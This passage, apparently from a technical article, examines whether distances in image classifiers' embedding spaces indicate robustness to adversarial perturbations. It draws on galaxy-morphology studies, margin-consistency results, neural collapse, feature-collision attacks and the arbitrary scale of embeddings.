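The loss compares the whole set of noisy-image embeddings with the whole set of clean-image embeddings, so it doesn't require a galaxy's noisy image to be embedded near its clean image, or even in the right class. Ćiprijanović and colleagues warn that this can be a problem when two datasets differ greatly or when one contains a class that the other lacks.

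The loss can also shrink without any overlap. If the widths $\sigma$ are fixed, spreading all the embeddings far apart sends every similarity score, and therefore the loss, towards zero. The published results don't establish that this happened to the galaxy networks, but domain adaptation could lengthen every distance in the embedding this way.

The two kinds of training differed in more than the extra loss term:

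| Setting | Ordinary training | Domain adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Images | Low-noise, labelled | Low-noise, labelled, plus high-noise, unlabelled |
| Loss | Cross-entropy | Cross-entropy + 0.05 × MMD |
| Weight decay | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
| Optimiser | Adam, with beta values 0.7 and 0.8 | Same |
| Initial learning rate | 0.00001 | Same |
| Batch size | 128 | Same |
| Length | Up to 100 epochs, with early stopping | Same |
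| Random seed | 0 | 0 |

Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, was ten times weaker under domain adaptation, which could by itself change the size of the embeddings. Early stopping can also end two runs at different points, and the team say that domain adaptation let ResNet18 train for longer. The effect on distance therefore can't be credited to the MMD term alone.

The study used a single seed, so it trained only one network for each combination of architecture and training method. Repeating the training from other random starting weights would show how much the distances vary by chance.

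### The distances and accuracies

The table gives the mean distance with its standard error, followed by the median, for those of the 150 attacked images whose classification flipped under both kinds of training.

| Network | Change to the image | Ordinary training | Domain adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 (136 images) | One pixel | 16.8 ± 0.4; 16.0 | 38.1 ± 1.3; 35.8 |
| ResNet18 (136 images) | More noise | 20.2 ± 1.0; 18.1 | 29.7 ± 1.5; 26.4 |
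| ConvNet (134 images) | One pixel | 3.1 ± 0.1; 2.8 | 4.1 ± 0.2; 3.6 |
| ConvNet (134 images) | More noise | 6.7 ± 0.2; 6.3 | 8.3 ± 0.3; 6.9 |

All four distances rose with domain adaptation. ResNet18's mean flip distance rose by a factor of about 2.3 and ConvNet's by about 1.3. The standard errors are small, but they reflect only variation between images, not between training runs. Flip distances varied a good deal from image to image. In the workshop version of the study, Ćiprijanović and colleagues give ResNet18's standard deviation as 5.0 without domain adaptation and 15.5 with it.

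The number of flips seems inconsistent with the networks' accuracy. The team describe the 150 images as a random sample of the test set, on which the ordinary ResNet18 was right 72% of the time. It should have labelled about 108 of them correctly, yet 136 reportedly went from a correct label to a wrong one. Either the sample wasn't purely random or the network had mislabelled some of the 136 images before the attack. For those images, the distance would not strictly be a flip distance.

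Accuracy on the full test set also changed:

| Network | Training | Low-noise accuracy | High-noise accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | Ordinary | 72% | 43% |
| ResNet18 | Domain adaptation | 82% | 66% |
| ConvNet | Ordinary | 70% | 48% |
| ConvNet | Domain adaptation | 69% | 57% |

The ordinary ResNet18 classified only 43% of noisy images correctly. Always answering "spiral" would have done nearly as well, because spirals make up 41% of the collection. Domain adaptation narrowed the gap between clean and noisy accuracy from 29 percentage points to 16 in ResNet18, and from 22 to 12 in ConvNet. This is good evidence of robustness to noise, but only to the kind of noise used to train the adapted networks.

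The team also compared whole distributions of distances using the Jensen-Shannon (JS) distance. Let $P$ be the distribution of flip distances under ordinary training, $Q$ the distribution under domain adaptation, and $R$ the average of the two. The JS distance is

$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}D_{\text{KL}}(P\,\|\,R) + \tfrac{1}{2}D_{\text{KL}}(Q\,\|\,R)},$$

where $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. The result is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap (or 0.83, if the logarithms are natural ones). For ResNet18's flip distances it was 0.64.

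The JS distance of 0.64 shows that the two distributions differ substantially, but not which network is more robust, because the formula is symmetric in $P$ and $Q$. If domain adaptation had shortened the flip distances from 38.1 to 16.8, with the same two distributions swapped, the JS distance would still have been 0.64. Ćiprijanović and colleagues nevertheless call a large JS distance here a good indicator of increased robustness.

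### One number, two interpretations

The team infer from the longer flip distances that accidental perturbations are less likely to change the label. Flip distance doesn't measure the distance to the boundary exactly, but even if it did, the team would still have to assume that a given perturbation moves the embedding about as far in both networks. If the boundary is twice as far away but every perturbation also moves the embedding twice as far, the network is no more robust.

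The noise measurements show that this assumption fails. Domain adaptation raised ResNet18's accuracy on noisy images from 43% to 66%, even though the same added noise moved its embeddings farther, by 29.7 on average compared with 20.2 after ordinary training. Distance alone would have suggested that the network had become less robust. The study therefore treats a longer distance as a sign of robustness when one pixel changes, but as a harmless side effect of better alignment when the noise changes.

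Ćiprijanović and colleagues do explain the second increase. After ordinary training, ResNet18 put nearly all the noisy images in one part of latent space, close to the clean mergers. In a plot of 250 galaxies, it labelled 88% of the noisy versions as mergers. The researchers describe all of these labels as incorrect, which can't be right for a network with 43% accuracy. Domain adaptation spread the noisy images over all three classes, and the team say this increased the average distance between the clean and noisy versions.

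The explanation seems incomplete. Other things being equal, a noisy spiral that was among the mergers and is now among the spirals should be closer to its clean version. The whole embedding may have become larger, so that even two points in the same class were further apart, but a uniform stretch can't fully explain the result because flip distance and noise displacement grew by different factors.

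The team caution that the increase in distance seen with noise will not necessarily occur with other datasets and networks, because the change depends on where ordinary training puts the unfamiliar images. If it puts them far from the familiar ones, domain adaptation will bring them closer and the distance will fall. Successful adaptation can therefore increase or decrease the distance, and only the accuracy shows whether it worked.

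The study has less evidence on one-pixel errors that doesn't rely on distance. Within 80 iterations, the attack flipped 136 of the 150 images (91%) in the adapted ResNet18. It flipped at least the same 136 in the ordinary ResNet18, so its success rate there was between 91% and 100%, and domain adaptation protected at most 14 images. The team also report that the attack needed more iterations to fool the adapted network. Iteration counts would be useful evidence because they don't depend on the units of the embedding, but the team give no averages. They acknowledge that 136 images are too few for a precise measurement and attribute the small number to the amount of computing the attack requires.

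### Why the team did not compare ConvNet with ResNet18

Distances between points tend to grow with the number of dimensions, so the team gave both architectures 256-dimensional embeddings. They reasoned that any remaining difference would come from the features each network had learned, which reflect its size and design. They still concluded that "we cannot directly compare the distance metrics" of the two networks, because the latent spaces are different. Instead, they looked at how each network changed with domain adaptation.

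The study's results show that a longer mean flip distance does not necessarily make one network more robust than another. The ordinary ResNet18 has a mean flip distance of 16.8, four times the adapted ConvNet's 4.1, but it loses 29 percentage points of accuracy when the images get noisier, while the adapted ConvNet loses only 12. The one-pixel attack succeeded on roughly nine in ten images in both networks.

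The team's objection also applies to the comparison they did make. The ordinary and adapted ResNet18 networks share an architecture and a random seed, but training gave them different weights and therefore different latent spaces. The study does not put distances in the two spaces on a common scale. The factor of 2.3, like the factor of four between ResNet18 and ConvNet, may therefore reflect a difference in robustness, scale or both.

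### What later galaxy studies measured

A later study, *E(2) Equivariant Neural Networks for Robust Galaxy Morphology Classification* (Pandya, Patel and colleagues, 2023), counted successful attacks directly. It compared an ordinary convolutional network (CNN) with equivariant networks on 17,736 real galaxy images in ten classes. Galaxies have no preferred orientation, so a classifier should give the same answer whichever way up the image is. An equivariant network's design guarantees that its internal features change in a predictable way when the image is rotated or, in some cases, reflected. Each equivariant network has a symmetry group. $C_N$ contains $N$ equally spaced rotations, and $D_N$ adds reflections.

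The team ran the one-pixel attack on all 3,542 test images with a population of 400 and up to 200 iterations. It fooled the CNN on 3.60% of the images (about 128) and $D_2$, the most resistant of the symmetric networks attacked, on 1.75% (about 62). More symmetry did not always help, as the rate was 2.05% for $D_4$, 2.31% for $D_8$ and 3.15% for $C_{16}$. The team lacked the computing power to attack $D_{16}$, which had the highest accuracy on clean images. Symmetry gave a larger advantage under noise. At a noise level of 50%, the accuracy of $D_{16}$ fell from 95% to 90%, while that of the CNN fell from 85% to 66%.

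These attack rates are far below the 91% for the earlier ResNet18, even though the search was longer. The images, classes and training all differ between the studies, so the gap can't be attributed to network design. Success rates can be meaningfully compared across networks only when the images and the attack are the same, as they were within the 2023 study.

Pandya and colleagues also tested whether more robust networks have longer flip distances, as *DeepAdversaries* had led them to expect, but didn't find this link. The mean distance was shorter in $D_2$, the network hardest to fool, than in the CNN. It was twice as long in $C_{16}$ as in the CNN, though $C_{16}$ was only slightly harder to fool.

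This is evidence against ranking different networks by flip distance, but the comparison is confounded. Each network's average covers only the images on which the attack fooled that network, so the averages come from different sets of images. The team also measured distance before the last three fully connected layers, so the vectors may not be embeddings in the strict sense used here. If each latent space has its own scale, the mismatch is unsurprising, because flip distance could be informative within one network and still fail to rank several.

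Pandya, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *SIDDA*, whose team includes Ćiprijanović, used embedding distance for a different purpose. SIDDA is a method of domain adaptation that replaces MMD with the Sinkhorn divergence, a measure based on the cheapest way to move one cloud of points onto another. A setting $\sigma$ controls how finely the method matches the two clouds. A small $\sigma$ gives a precise but slow match, and a very large one makes the measure behave like MMD. SIDDA keeps recalculating $\sigma$ during training:

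$$\sigma = \max\left(0.05 \cdot \max_{i,j}\|z_i - u_j\|,\; 0.01\right)$$

Here $z_i$ and $u_j$ are embeddings from the two datasets. The scale of the alignment is a twentieth of the largest distance between any $z_i$ and $u_j$, in the network's current units. Before measuring distances, the method applies layer normalisation, which shifts and rescales the numbers in each embedding to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Apart from any learned rescaling, every 256-dimensional embedding then has length 16, which keeps the scale from drifting.

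On digits against photographic backgrounds, with noise added to the second dataset, a CNN scored 68.3% on the noisy images without domain adaptation, 68.9% with MMD and 76.2% with SIDDA. The MMD version used a single fixed width of 0.05, which gives two embeddings 1 unit apart a similarity of $e^{-200}$, or practically zero. If most of the normalised embeddings were at least that far apart, MMD provided almost no training signal, and its poor result may be due more to the choice of width than to MMD itself.

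SIDDA used its distances to set the scale of the alignment, not to score robustness. Pandya and colleagues judged the outcome mainly by accuracy and by calibration, which is how closely a network's confidence matches how often it is right. They trained every model three times, with different random seeds. In a test on real galaxies, they used labelled images from one sky survey and unlabelled images from another. Accuracy on the second survey rose from 70.7% to 77.5% for a CNN and from 79.5% to 83.1% for a $D_4$ network. They also used the JS distance, but measured it between the two datasets' embeddings within one network, where a smaller value means better alignment.

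## When distance in the embedding reflects robustness to changes in the input

The feature extractor $h$ may turn a small change in the pixels into a large movement of the embedding, or a large change into almost none. Even a small change to the image might therefore move its embedding across a large latent margin, so the margin is evidence of robustness only if something limits how far $h$ can move the embedding for a given change to the image.

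### From latent margin to input margin

The limit is the Lipschitz constant of $h$, the smallest number $L$ for which

$$\|h(x_1)-h(x_2)\|_2 \le L\,\|x_1-x_2\|_2$$

holds for every pair of inputs. If $L = 2$, two photographs that are 1 apart in pixel space have embeddings at most 2 apart.

Let $m(x)$ be the latent margin of an image $x$. A perturbation $\delta$ that changes the label must move the embedding by at least $m(x)$, because no boundary is closer. But it can't move the embedding by more than $L\|\delta\|$. So $L\|\delta\| \ge m(x)$ for every perturbation that changes the label, including the smallest, and therefore

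$$d_{\text{in}}(x) \ge \frac{m(x)}{L}.$$

This guarantee is in the L2 norm. For a CIFAR-10 image, a perturbation's L2 norm can be up to $\sqrt{3072} \approx 55$ times its L-infinity norm. A guarantee of 0.5 in L2 therefore covers only about 2.3/255 in L-infinity.

Flip distance can't replace the latent margin in the bound. In the earlier example, the latent margin was 1.41 and the attack moved the embedding by 4.53. If $L = 1$, no perturbation shorter than 1.41 can change the label. Dividing 4.53 by $L$ gives a minimum length for the perturbation the attack found, but a different perturbation might cross the boundary after moving the embedding by only 1.41.

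Now suppose two networks classify the same photograph.

| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Latent margin | 3 | 6 |
| Lipschitz constant of $h$ | 2 | 12 |
| Guaranteed input margin (L2) | 1.5 | 0.5 |

Network B has twice the latent margin and a third of the guarantee.

A weaker guarantee doesn't prove that B is less robust, because $L$ is a worst case over all pairs of inputs, and $h$ may stretch distances much less near this photograph. Suppose that B stretches distances by a factor of at most 3 among inputs within 2 of the photograph. A perturbation shorter than 2 then moves the embedding by less than 6, so it can't reach the boundary, and B's input margin is at least 2, which is better than A's guarantee. *Margin and Consistency Supervision for Calibrated and Robust Vision Models* (2026) gives a theorem in which the ratio of the logit margin to a local Lipschitz constant of this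 kind controls the robustness radius.

The trouble is that $L$ is usually unknown. Multiplying the constants of the individual layers gives a valid upper bound, but often a very loose one. Ten layers that each stretch distances by at most 2 give a bound of $2^{10} = 1{,}024$. The network reaches it only if each layer sends its most stretched direction into the direction that the next layer stretches most. Ngnawé and colleagues cite proofs that computing a network's constant exactly is NP-hard and that no efficient algorithm computes the local version. The latent margin was attractive because its formula leaves out $h$, but turning it into a guarantee brings $h$ back. (Some network designs keep $L$ small by construction, usually at a cost in accuracy.)

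The training method presented with the 2026 theorem uses an extra loss as a substitute for $L$. This loss penalises differences between the output probabilities for an image and for a randomly perturbed copy. It therefore controls the average effect of random perturbations, whereas $L$ describes the worst case. The average and worst-case effects can differ greatly, as with random noise and attacks.

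A larger $L$ makes the detector in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reject more unaltered images. If a perturbation no longer than $\varepsilon$ has changed an image's label, the altered image must still be close to the boundary. Its logit margin is at most $cL\varepsilon$, where $L$ is now the Lipschitz constant of the whole network and $c$ is a fixed number. The detector rejects images whose logit margin is below a threshold of this form, which rises with $L$.

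Zhang and colleagues consider the numerical bounds on $L$ for standard networks vacuous, so they estimate a value near each image instead. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$ in L2, one version of the detector rejected 93.6% of unaltered images on a CIFAR-10 network with standard training. Hardly any image in that network had a logit margin large compared with the estimated stretch. On an adversarially trained network, the detector rejected 32.2% of unaltered images and still detected at least 99% of the adversarial examples.

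### Ranking images within one network

If $L$ were known, a latent distance would guarantee some robustness to input changes. Many uses only require knowing which images are most at risk, and for that it is enough that images with longer latent margins also have longer input margins.

Ngnawé and colleagues call a model margin-consistent if its logit margin $d_{\text{out}}$ puts all inputs in the same order as the input margin does:

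$$d_{\text{in}}(x_1) \le d_{\text{in}}(x_2) \iff d_{\text{out}}(x_1) \le d_{\text{out}}(x_2).$$

They prove that a model is margin-consistent if and only if, for every perturbation size $\varepsilon$, some threshold $\lambda$ on the logit margin separates the vulnerable images, those with input margins up to $\varepsilon$, from the rest without error.

To see why consistency is enough, let $x_0$ be the image with the largest input margin among the test images whose input margins are at most $\varepsilon$, and let $\lambda = d_{\text{out}}(x_0)$. Any other test image has an input margin of at most $\varepsilon$ exactly when its input margin is no larger than $x_0$'s. By consistency, this happens exactly when its logit margin is at most $\lambda$.

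To see why consistency is necessary, suppose the logit margins put two images in the wrong order. Image 1 has a logit margin of 1 and an input margin of 6/255, while image 2 has a logit margin of 2 and an input margin of 3/255. At $\varepsilon$ = 3/255, only image 2 is vulnerable. Any logit-margin threshold high enough to flag it also flags image 1.

The theorem nearly restates the definition, and real models satisfy the condition only approximately. Ngnawé and colleagues use Kendall's rank correlation $\tau$ to measure how close a model comes. $\tau$ is the share of image pairs that have the same order under both margins, minus the share that have opposite orders. Without ties, a $\tau$ of 0.75 means that 87.5% of pairs have the same order under both margins.

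They tested 32 adversarially trained models, 19 on CIFAR-10 and 13 on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. Most came from RobustBench, a public library of robust models. They estimated the input margins of all 10,000 test images using the FAB attack, with no limit on the size of the perturbation. The correlation was between 0.68 and 0.85 for 30 of the models, but only 0.28 and 0.43 for the other two, both CIFAR-10 models.

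In those 30 models, the logit margin identifies vulnerable images well but imperfectly. An image counted as vulnerable if its input margin was at most 8/255. A random vulnerable image had a smaller logit margin than a random robust one 93% to 98% of the time. A logit-margin threshold low enough to flag only 95% of the vulnerable images still flagged 12% to 33% of the robust ones.

The results also hold for the latent margin itself. Ngnawé and colleagues calculated it exactly for 26 of the models, and no correlation changed by more than 0.04. They also measured how far the embedding moved between each image and the adversarial example FAB found. This flip distance correlated with both the input margin and the logit margin. FAB is designed to minimise the change to the image, so overshoot should matter less here than in the galaxy studies.

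The pattern also held for ten CIFAR-10 models trained to resist L2 perturbations, with correlations of 0.66 to 0.80, and for five ImageNet models tested on 1,000 images, with correlations of 0.63 to 0.78. But all of these models were trained for robustness. Ngnawé and colleagues left out ordinary networks because nearly all images are vulnerable in such networks, which makes a ranking by input margin less meaningful. The galaxy networks of Ćiprijanović and colleagues had no adversarial training, so this evidence doesn't show that distance ranks images correctly in them.

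### Why the ranking might hold

A small Lipschitz constant does not explain the correlation. It caps the latent margin at $L$ times the input margin, but the latent margin can be much smaller. For example, if $L = 2$, two images with input margins of 1 and 3 could have latent margins of 1.8 and 0.5, which are within the limits of 2 and 6 but reverse the order.

Ngnawé and colleagues suggest that $h$ may behave locally like an isometry, a function that preserves distances, apart from a scaling factor $\kappa$:

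$$\|x-x'\| = \kappa\,\|h(x)-h(x')\|.$$

Because $h$ compresses 3,072 numbers into far fewer, it can't preserve distances in every direction. The hypothesis needs to hold only for directions perpendicular to the decision boundary. If it does, the boundary point nearest to the image would map to the boundary point nearest to the embedding, and the input margin would be $\kappa$ times the latent margin.

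The ranking also holds only if $\kappa$ is nearly the same for every image. If $\kappa$ were 1 near one image and 3 near another, latent margins of 2 and 1 would correspond to input margins of 2 and 3, reversing the order.

The correlations with flip distance fit this hypothesis but don't establish it, because rank correlation doesn't depend on the shape of an increasing relationship. It would be just as high if the input margin grew with the square root of the latent margin, which no constant $\kappa$ could produce.

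The two exceptions, labelled DI0 and XU80, are both WideResNets, wider versions of the ResNet design, and both were trained with methods designed to enlarge the input margin directly. The training method doesn't seem to explain the exceptions, because a related model trained for L2 robustness scored 0.66. Lack of robustness doesn't explain them either, since XU80 had a robust accuracy of 63.89%, the third highest of the 19 CIFAR-10 models.

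These two models' embeddings did contain information about input margins. Ngnawé and colleagues trained a small second network, with five layers of 512 units, to predict the input margin from the embedding. They used 5,000 training images whose margins they had already estimated with the attack, holding back 1,000 of them for validation. Using the predicted value, which they call a pseudo-margin, raised the correlation from 0.28 to 0.57 for DI0 and from 0.43 to 0.62 for XU80. At the setting that catches 95% of vulnerable images, the false alarm rate fell from 83% for both models to 51% for DI0 and 33% for XU80.

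So an embedding can contain information about robustness that its straight-line distance to the boundary doesn't reflect. Extracting that information took thousands of attacks on the input, the computation that latent distance was supposed to avoid.

A 2026 follow-up on lung cancer, *Margin-Consistent Deep Subtyping of Invasive Lung Adenocarcinoma via Perturbation Fidelity* (Sabouri Rad, Huang and colleagues), reports high correlations but does not test the link between latent margins and input margins. It classifies 143 microscope slides into five subtypes and reports Kendall correlations of 0.88 in training and 0.64 in validation for what it calls feature–logit alignment. It computes margin consistency from logit differences and latent margins, which both come from the same logits. A correlation between them mainly reflects how evenly the head's weight vectors are spaced, and would not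 measure how much a slide image has to change before its predicted subtype changes.

### Why a ranking of images does not rank models

Margin consistency is defined by comparing two images in one model. Multiplying every logit margin in that model by ten would not change the order of the images, so the model would be just as consistent. The definition therefore doesn't determine whether a margin of 5 means the same thing in two different models.

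In practice the meaning varies widely. For each model, Ngnawé and colleagues report the logit margin below which an image has to be flagged in order to catch 95% of those vulnerable at 8/255. Across the CIFAR-10 models, these thresholds run from 1.20 to 11.04. Differences in architecture are not the main reason, as five models with the same ResNet-18 design show:

| Model | Rank correlation | Threshold on the logit margin | Robust accuracy |
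|---|---|---|---|
| MD0 | 0.75 | 11.04 | 36.91% |
| MR0 | 0.68 | 8.35 | 39.12% |
| TR0 | 0.74 | 4.11 | 42.23% |
| SE10 | 0.74 | 2.83 | 55.54% |
| AD10 | 0.82 | 1.20 | 51.06% |

An image with a logit margin of 5 would count as vulnerable in MD0 and MR0 and as robust in the other three models. MD0 and MR0 have the highest thresholds and are also the least robust of the five. Converting the logit margins to latent margins would change the thresholds, but margin consistency gives no reason to expect the converted thresholds to agree across models.

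A threshold fitted to a particular model is still useful. For each model, Ngnawé and colleagues attacked 500 random test images, chose the threshold that best reproduced the robust accuracy on those images, and applied it to all 10,000. The estimates were close to the published robust accuracies for the strongly consistent models and poor for DI0 and XU80. These estimates allow a comparison between models, but the common unit comes from the 500 attacks on each model.

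### Neural collapse and the jump between classes

The link between the two margins can fail badly in networks with ordinary training. The clearest evidence comes from networks that have trained long past the point where they label every training image correctly. Their embeddings settle into a pattern that Papyan, Han and Donoho named neural collapse in 2020. As Su, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness*, describe it, four things happen together:

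- The embeddings of each class shrink towards a single point, the class mean.
- The class means end up at equal distances from their common centre and at equal angles to one another. Three classes form an equilateral triangle and four form a regular tetrahedron.
- Each class's weight vector in the head points in the same direction as its class mean, measured from the centre.
- The head's label becomes the class whose mean is nearest to the embedding.

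(The Su of the one-pixel attack is a different researcher.)

With $C$ classes, the cosine of the angle between any two class means is $-1/(C-1)$. For CIFAR-10 this gives 96.4°. If each mean is at distance $r$ from the centre, the distance between two means is

$$r\sqrt{\frac{2C}{C-1}} \approx 1.49\,r \quad \text{for } C = 10.$$

The boundary lies halfway, so every training image has a latent margin of about $0.75\,r$.

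Under perfect collapse, the latent margin is the same for all training images, so it can't rank them, even though their input margins can still differ. Ngnawé and colleagues acknowledge that collapse could destroy margin consistency. But they point out that real networks don't collapse completely, and argue that each image's small remaining offset from its class mean carries the information about its input margin.

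Su and colleagues tested how well the pattern withstands perturbations. They trained two convolutional networks, a VGG and a ResNet18, for 400 epochs on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and repeated each run three times. They then attacked the training images with ten steps of PGD, changing each pixel value by at most 8/255, which reduced accuracy to zero.

The regular pattern disappeared when Su and colleagues grouped the attacked images by their true class, but it partly returned when they grouped them by the label the network now gave. For instance, the mean embedding of the images newly labelled "dog" pointed in almost the same direction as the mean of the real dogs. They call this cluster leaping. The lengths of the new means varied, so the match is in angle rather than position, and an attacked embedding may stop short of the wrong class's mean or go beyond it.

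The team also tried attacks targeted at a chosen class, turning class 1 into class 2, class 2 into class 3 and so on. Every attack succeeded. The resulting means were again at nearly equal angles, with unequal lengths and more scatter within each group.

A network like this can have a very long flip distance even though it is extremely fragile. A barely visible change to the input is enough to move its embedding from one class mean to another, a distance of $1.49\,r$. That is twice the latent margin, and no two classes in the pattern are farther apart. Some of the distance is overshoot, but a reader who saw only the flip distance would wrongly conclude that the network is robust.

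Random noise also makes the network's embeddings look more stable than they are. Su and colleagues added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 8/255 to each pixel value, and the collapsed pattern hardly changed. But the attack shows that $h$ stretches a few directions enormously, and random noise mostly misses them.

After adversarial training, clean and attacked training images form the same regular pattern in the embedding, with more scatter among the attacked ones. Attacked images stay near the mean of their true class, and the network classifies all of them correctly, whereas the ordinarily trained network misclassifies every attacked training image. Despite this difference in robustness, clean training images form approximately the same shape in both networks, so their latent margins are about the same multiple of $r$.

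A network can be robust without collapse, however. TRADES, another robust training method, penalises differences between a network's outputs for clean and attacked images. After TRADES, Su and colleagues found no regular pattern and about ten times as much scatter as after standard adversarial training.

These findings apply to training images. Collapse doesn't extend to test images in ordinary networks, and it extends even less well in robustly trained ones, whose accuracy on attacked test images was below 40%. Early stopping may also have ended the galaxy networks' training well before this phase. Cluster leaping shows that a long flip distance can accompany extreme fragility, but it doesn't show that this happened in any particular galaxy network.

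The choice of layer also matters. Su and colleagues built simple classifiers that label an image by the nearest class mean in an earlier layer of an ordinary network. Those built on early layers still correctly labelled about 40% of the images that had fooled the full network. *Standard adversarial attacks only fool the final layer*, a workshop paper on ResNet152 networks fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, similarly found that early and intermediate layers mostly continued to represent an attacked image as its original class. The same perturbation can therefore have little effect in one layer and a large effect in another. So a distance measured a few layers before the head, as in the study by Pandya and colleagues, need not behave like a flip distance in the penultimate layer.

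### Different images with the same embedding

Cluster leaping moves an image to the region of another class. An attacker can be more precise and give one image nearly the same embedding as another specific image. Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, began with a source image and an unrelated guide image. They searched for a version of the source with an embedding as close as possible to the guide's:

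$$\min_{\delta}\; \|h(x_{\text{source}}+\delta)-h(x_{\text{guide}})\|_2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon.$$

They tested more than 20,000 pairs on Caffenet, an early ImageNet network with 4,096 numbers in its penultimate layer. With $\varepsilon$ = 10/255, which leaves the source looking almost unchanged, the final distance to the guide's embedding averaged 12% of the original distance, and with 5/255 it averaged 32%. By the triangle inequality, an embedding that ends 12% of the original distance from the guide must have moved at least 88% of that distance.

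The search used no class labels, yet in a sample of 100 random pairs, 95 of the altered images took the guide's label and none kept the source's. Only 8% of altered images were closer to their source in latent space than two images of the source's class typically are to each other. So an image can be almost identical to another in pixels but further from it in latent space than a different picture of the same kind of object is.

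Training may not be the cause. Sabour and colleagues repeated the search on networks with random weights. With orthonormal weights, the average remaining distance at 10/255 was again 12%, and with ordinary random weights it was 26%. This suggests the architecture itself lets small changes in the input steer the embedding.

Large image networks are commonly easy to steer, but not always. The method did not always work without visible changes to low-resolution images or handwritten characters, and it often failed in the penultimate layer of a network fine-tuned to recognise photographic styles.

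Adversarial training makes such matches much harder to produce. Engstrom and colleagues ran their own matching experiment on an adversarially trained ResNet-50, limiting the L2 norm of the change to the input. The search got close to the target's embedding only when the limit was much larger than the perturbations used in training.

These collisions can also define a measure of robustness. Suppose an attacker can alter a cat and a dog, each by no more than $\varepsilon$, so that they get the same embedding. No head can then label both altered images correctly, because it receives the same vector for each. A framework by Bhagoji and colleagues takes the smallest change that makes two images collide and calculates from it the best robust accuracy that any classifier built on the feature extractor could reach.

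Wang and Cullina (2026) explain in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of CNNs Layer by Layer* why this measure is incomplete. The framework treats a feature extractor as perfectly robust if it never gives two different inputs the same output, however badly it distorts distances, because later layers could in principle undo the distortion. It therefore attributes any lack of robustness to layers that reduce the number of dimensions. The intermediate layers of convolutional networks usually have far more dimensions than the input, so the framework can't distinguish their separate contributions.

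To fix this, they follow the layer with a random linear projection to a lower-dimensional space and look for collisions there. Two inputs can collide after the projection even if they don't collide in the layer itself. This gives informative results for the large intermediate layers, but it measures the layer together with a projection that the real network doesn't contain.

### Long distances in untrained networks

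If long distances between embeddings reflect what a network has learned, they should be longer in a trained network than in one with random weights. Khaitan and Banerjee (2026) tested this on ImageNet in *A New Framework to Analyse the Distributional Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*. They measured the average Euclidean distance between the activations of images from different classes and between those of images from the same class.

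They compared it with their own measure, which is based on the connections the network uses for each class. A connection's contribution is its weight multiplied by the activation it receives. For each image, the method marks the connections with large contributions. It then records how often each connection is marked for each class and uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence to calculate how much these frequencies differ between classes.

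| Network | Training | Euclidean distance between classes | Euclidean distance within classes | Connection-based separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | None | 13.6 | 13.4 | 0.008 |
| InceptionV3 | Random labels | 29.6 | 29.3 | 0.012 |
| InceptionV3 | Correct labels | 15.7 | 15.5 | 0.365 |
| ResNet50 | None | 21.1 | 20.7 | 0.009 |
| ResNet50 | Correct labels | 13.7 | 13.3 | 0.227 |
| ViT-B/32 | None | 30.9 | 28.1 | 0.000 |
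| ViT-B/32 | Correct labels | 24.3 | 18.1 | 0.121 |

Training shortened the Euclidean distance between classes in ResNet50 and in ViT-B/32, a transformer. In InceptionV3, the distance was longest in the network trained on randomly shuffled labels, which can only memorise its training images. The connection-based measure was higher after training on correct labels in all three architectures. It fell sharply on ImageNet-R, a collection of cartoons, toys and other stylised versions of the same classes. In InceptionV3, for example, it fell from 0.365 to 0.064.

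Khaitan and Banerjee use class separation as a stand-in for robustness and don't measure flip distance, so their results don't show that the connection-based measure predicts how much an image can change before its label does. The comparison does show that Euclidean distance can be large even when a network has learned nothing useful.

Much of the variation in distance is in overall scale. In InceptionV3, training on random labels more than doubled the distances both between and within classes, so the classes were no better separated relative to their spread. In ViT-B/32, training shortened both distances, but the ratio of between-class to within-class distance rose from 1.10 to 1.34.

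## Why the scale of an embedding is arbitrary

Editing a classifier's weights can make all its latent distances ten times as long without changing its logits for any image. The edited network makes the same mistakes and has the same input margins, so it is just as robust. Latent distance therefore depends partly on the arbitrary scale of a network's embeddings, which can differ between networks.

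### The same logits from a different embedding

Take any invertible matrix $A$. Replace every embedding $z$ by $Az$ and every class's weight vector $w_k$ by $A^{-\top}w_k$, where $A^{-\top}$ is the transpose of the inverse of $A$. Leave the biases alone. The new logit for class $k$ is

$$(A^{-\top}w_k)\cdot(Az) + b_k = w_k^{\top}A^{-1}A\,z + b_k = w_k\cdot z + b_k,$$

which is the old logit. For a 64-number embedding, $A$ has 4,096 entries, and almost any choice of them works.

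Distances don't cancel in this way. If a perturbation moves the old embedding by $\eta$, it moves the new one by $A\eta$, which usually has a different length. The distance from an image of class $i$ to the boundary with class $c$ becomes

$$\frac{g}{\|A^{-\top}(w_i-w_c)\|}.$$

The numerator $g$ is the gap between two logits, so it stays the same. The denominator can be any positive number, depending on $A$. A suitable choice of $A$ can therefore give an image a latent margin of 0.001 or 1,000 without changing any predictions.

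In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) study this freedom in networks with two linear layers. In one demonstration, the network learns where items belong in a hierarchy, and they choose weights that arrange the items' hidden representations in the shape of an elephant while keeping the outputs correct. They also prove that requiring robustness to input noise doesn't determine the geometry of the hidden layer, but requiring robustness to weight noise does.

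### Rotation, uniform scaling and unequal scaling

If $A$ is a rotation, it preserves Euclidean length, so $\|A\eta\| = \|\eta\|$ for every $\eta$. Latent displacement, flip distance and latent margin therefore don't change.

Other measurements depend on the choice of axes. Rotating the displacement $(1, 0)$ by 45° gives $(0.71, 0.71)$, so its L-infinity norm falls from 1 to 0.71. *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations* (Karasan, 2026) examines a procedure that estimates the effective number of dimensions of a language model's internal vectors. The procedure shuffles each coordinate separately to estimate how much structure would arise by chance, so its result also depends on the axes. In one version of the experiment, changing the axes while preserving the model's outputs changed the estimate for 1,141 of 1,200 passages of text.

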